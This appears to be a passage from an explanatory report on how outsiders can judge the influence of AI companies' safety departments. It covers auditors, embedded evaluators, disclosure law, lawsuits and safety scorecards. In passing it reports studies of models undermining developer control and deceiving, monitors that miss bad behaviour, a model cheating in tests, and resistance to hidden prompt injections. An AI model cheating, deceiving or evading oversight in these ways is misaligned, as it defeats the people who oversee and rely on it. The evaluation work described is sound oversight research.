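Much of a good department's influence happens in conversation and leaves no record. The better safety researchers get on with product teams, the less evidence an outsider will find, so a department often in the news for fighting product teams may have less influence than one that gets no coverage.

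Companies may also keep quiet about vetoes, because announcing one would reveal an unreleased model to rivals. Suppose that over two years a company that wants results has a 50% chance of stopping at least one release, and a company that wants to look responsible has a 5% chance. If every such veto became public, the chance of seeing none would be 50% at the first company and 95% at the second, a ratio of about 0.53. If outsiders had only a one-in-five chance of hearing about a veto, those chances would be 90% and 99%, a ratio of about 0.91, and seeing no veto would be almost no evidence of which kind of company it was.

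A veto that comes to light by accident, for example in a lawsuit, is better evidence than one in a press release, because a company that wants to look responsible has a strong incentive to announce its vetoes.

It is also hard to know why other staff say nothing. If three of 40 researchers resign in protest, the other 37 may be content, have shares to lose, or dislike publicity. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quoted Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, who wrote that former colleagues worried about the company searching their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account. When contented employees do speak, people tend to discount their praise because they are on the payroll.

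### Questions to ask a company

Biddle and colleagues, whose theory of power inside organisations helped to identify symbolic departments, also wrote three groups of questions for journalists, auditors and other investigators.

The first group of questions is about whether a company has a real ethics office. An investigator would ask which values the office promotes and whether it has worked out what they mean for the company. The investigator would also ask whether the office gives the people who build the products specific requirements, such as not using certain data, and whether staff can report problems to it in confidence.

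The second group of questions is about the office's power. Must projects get its approval, and has it ever refused? Do other teams follow its rules consistently? Another useful question is what would go wrong for the company if the office disappeared. If the company can't name anything, the office probably has little power.

The third group of questions is about whether a powerful office can do its job, and who watches it. They cover the office's budget, how many staff it has compared with the number of people building AI, whether the company can fire members of the office, and whether current and former employees may criticise the company. The answers help to detect an office that is too small for its task or has started protecting the company from its own rules.

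Biddle and colleagues add a rule for interpreting the replies. A company that advertises its ethics takes on a duty to answer these questions in good faith. If it gives information that supports favourable answers to the first two groups of questions, an outsider has good reason to think the office is real. If it refuses, or sends a link to its marketing, an outsider has reason to suspect ethics washing. However, a sincere company might also fail to reply.

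The rule about refusals is easier to accept than the rule about good answers. A company with a sham office can hire someone to write thoughtful replies, so such replies are about as likely from a sham office as from a sincere one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), unless they include something an outsider can check, like the name of a product the office rejected and the date it did so. Refusals to answer are also ambiguous, because a sincere company may decline on the advice of cautious lawyers.

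The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers a rough test of the rule that silence should be treated as a bad sign. The institute sent companies a survey with 34 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing policies. Of the nine companies graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. The three that failed overall, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were among the four that didn't. But their grades weren't independent of their silence, because the graders used the replies as evidence and also graded companies on whether they replied.

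### Auditors

An auditor could ask the same questions and then look at the records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how this might work for the most advanced AI companies. (Brundage used to lead OpenAI's AGI Readiness team.) Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

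One proposal sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides, and the conclusions mostly cover a particular system. Level 1 is the best that anyone does now and the proposed minimum for advanced AI. At Level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

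The level affects how much a result shows. At Level 1, an honest company would probably get a clean report, but so would a dishonest one that chose carefully what to hand over.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access that includes compute allocation records, governance records and interviews with staff, which would help with the best indicators in the table. The compute records would have settled the argument over OpenAI's promise of 20%, and the governance records would show a veto. But an audit goes out of date, sometimes within days, so they want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

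Auditors can confirm that a company ran its tests honestly, but they are less help in judging whether the safety research is any good. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results mean much outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

The company being audited usually pays the auditor, as in accounting, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the company. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also standardise the terms of audits so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and set up a body to audit the auditors. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

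OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which all signed a White House accord on AI, have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each is also supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety by then, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

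The hiring itself will give an outsider almost no evidence either way, because all six companies have promised it and it costs them little. The contract terms should be more informative, if the companies publish them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside assessors already work in the companies' offices. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, had Anthropic computers and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

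METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence means.

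Redactions mattered much less in an earlier exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and said that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The speed of a company's research is a more valuable secret, which may explain the difference. If so, outside assessors will be least able to show their evidence on the subjects companies most want to hide from rivals, whatever the companies' motives.

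OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its people will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour like deception. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

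In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk in detail. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

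The approved list seriously limits what an outsider can learn about whether a safety department has influence. A company with something to hide would leave its unhappiest researchers off the list, and a frightened researcher won't ask her employer for permission to complain. Apollo does have the right to explain publicly how its work was limited, so readers may at least learn that the list restricted its work.

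These assessments also examine models and safeguards far more than departments. An assessor may discover that a monitoring system misses a fifth of the bad behaviour without asking whether a safety team had warned about it a year earlier. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. The same is true of the work of the company's own researchers, and an assessor with access to both their findings and the company's decisions could ask how often managers had overruled them.

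Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. A nonprofit with its own funding is more independent, but it still depends on the company to invite it back.

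### Disclosure and whistleblower law

A law can make a company's statements more believable by punishing false ones. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on catastrophic risks when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An outsider can therefore trust a specific claim, such as that a company ran a certain test, more than the same claim made in 2023.

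SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A company can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger if they report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, but this protection doesn't cover reports to journalists.

The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that follow its code of practice send detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public doesn't see most of their contents. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2026. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes to the press after an official report got no proper response. Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law instead.

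Regulators can see more than the public and can demand answers, so they are well placed to check whether a company followed its own framework. They are less able to judge whether its researchers changed anything the law doesn't cover. Taxpayers fund regulators, which avoids the auditor's conflict of interest. Companies pay for their own compliance, and a whistleblower may lose her career even if she wins her case.

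*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would go further. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't take effect for 18 months, and none of the three has passed.

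### Court records

Lawsuits can produce evidence that companies never volunteer. A court can order a company to hand over messages and drafts that its executives wrote without expecting outsiders to read them, so the documents are hard to fake afterward. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' intentions public, and jurors in Los Angeles saw Meta's internal research.

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are one side's accusations, but if the case gets far enough, it could reveal what OpenAI's safety staff recommended before the break-in and who turned them down. No auditor or journalist has established either.

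Court records have drawbacks as evidence. They arrive years late, and lawyers choose the worst documents they can find, so the ordinary days when managers took the researchers' advice won't appear. A company may settle before the documents become public, or persuade the judge to seal them. Suing also costs money, which taxpayers cover in a case like California's, so this evidence exists only for harms that someone thought worth suing over.

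### Scorecards

A reader short on time will probably look at a scorecard. The newest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven experts graded the companies using public documents and the survey, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On governance and accountability, the part most relevant to a department's power, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

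The index is good for checking whether a company has published a policy and whether that policy has obvious gaps. It is also useful for following a company over time, because most of its indicators stay the same. It can't show whether anyone inside the company uses the policy. For example, the index rates the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but reports that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

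Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. The institute also stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in, Astra's delay and the dismissals. As a campaigning nonprofit, it doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, but it may be inclined to grade them harshly.

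The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures only how much companies disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). New criteria may explain some of the fall. IBM scored 95, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in the middle. IBM's score shows that it discloses a lot about its models, but not whether its researchers can stop a model's release.

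Some scorecards test the models rather than the companies' policies. Gray Swan, a security start-up, found that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of its test runs, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Yet two other Google models were the best at resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document. Differences between safety departments presumably don't explain Google's mixed results. A model's behaviour depends on its size, its training and how much time the company had, as well as on the advice of its safety staff.

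Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose models it grades, although one Nvidia model did worst at resisting hidden instructions.
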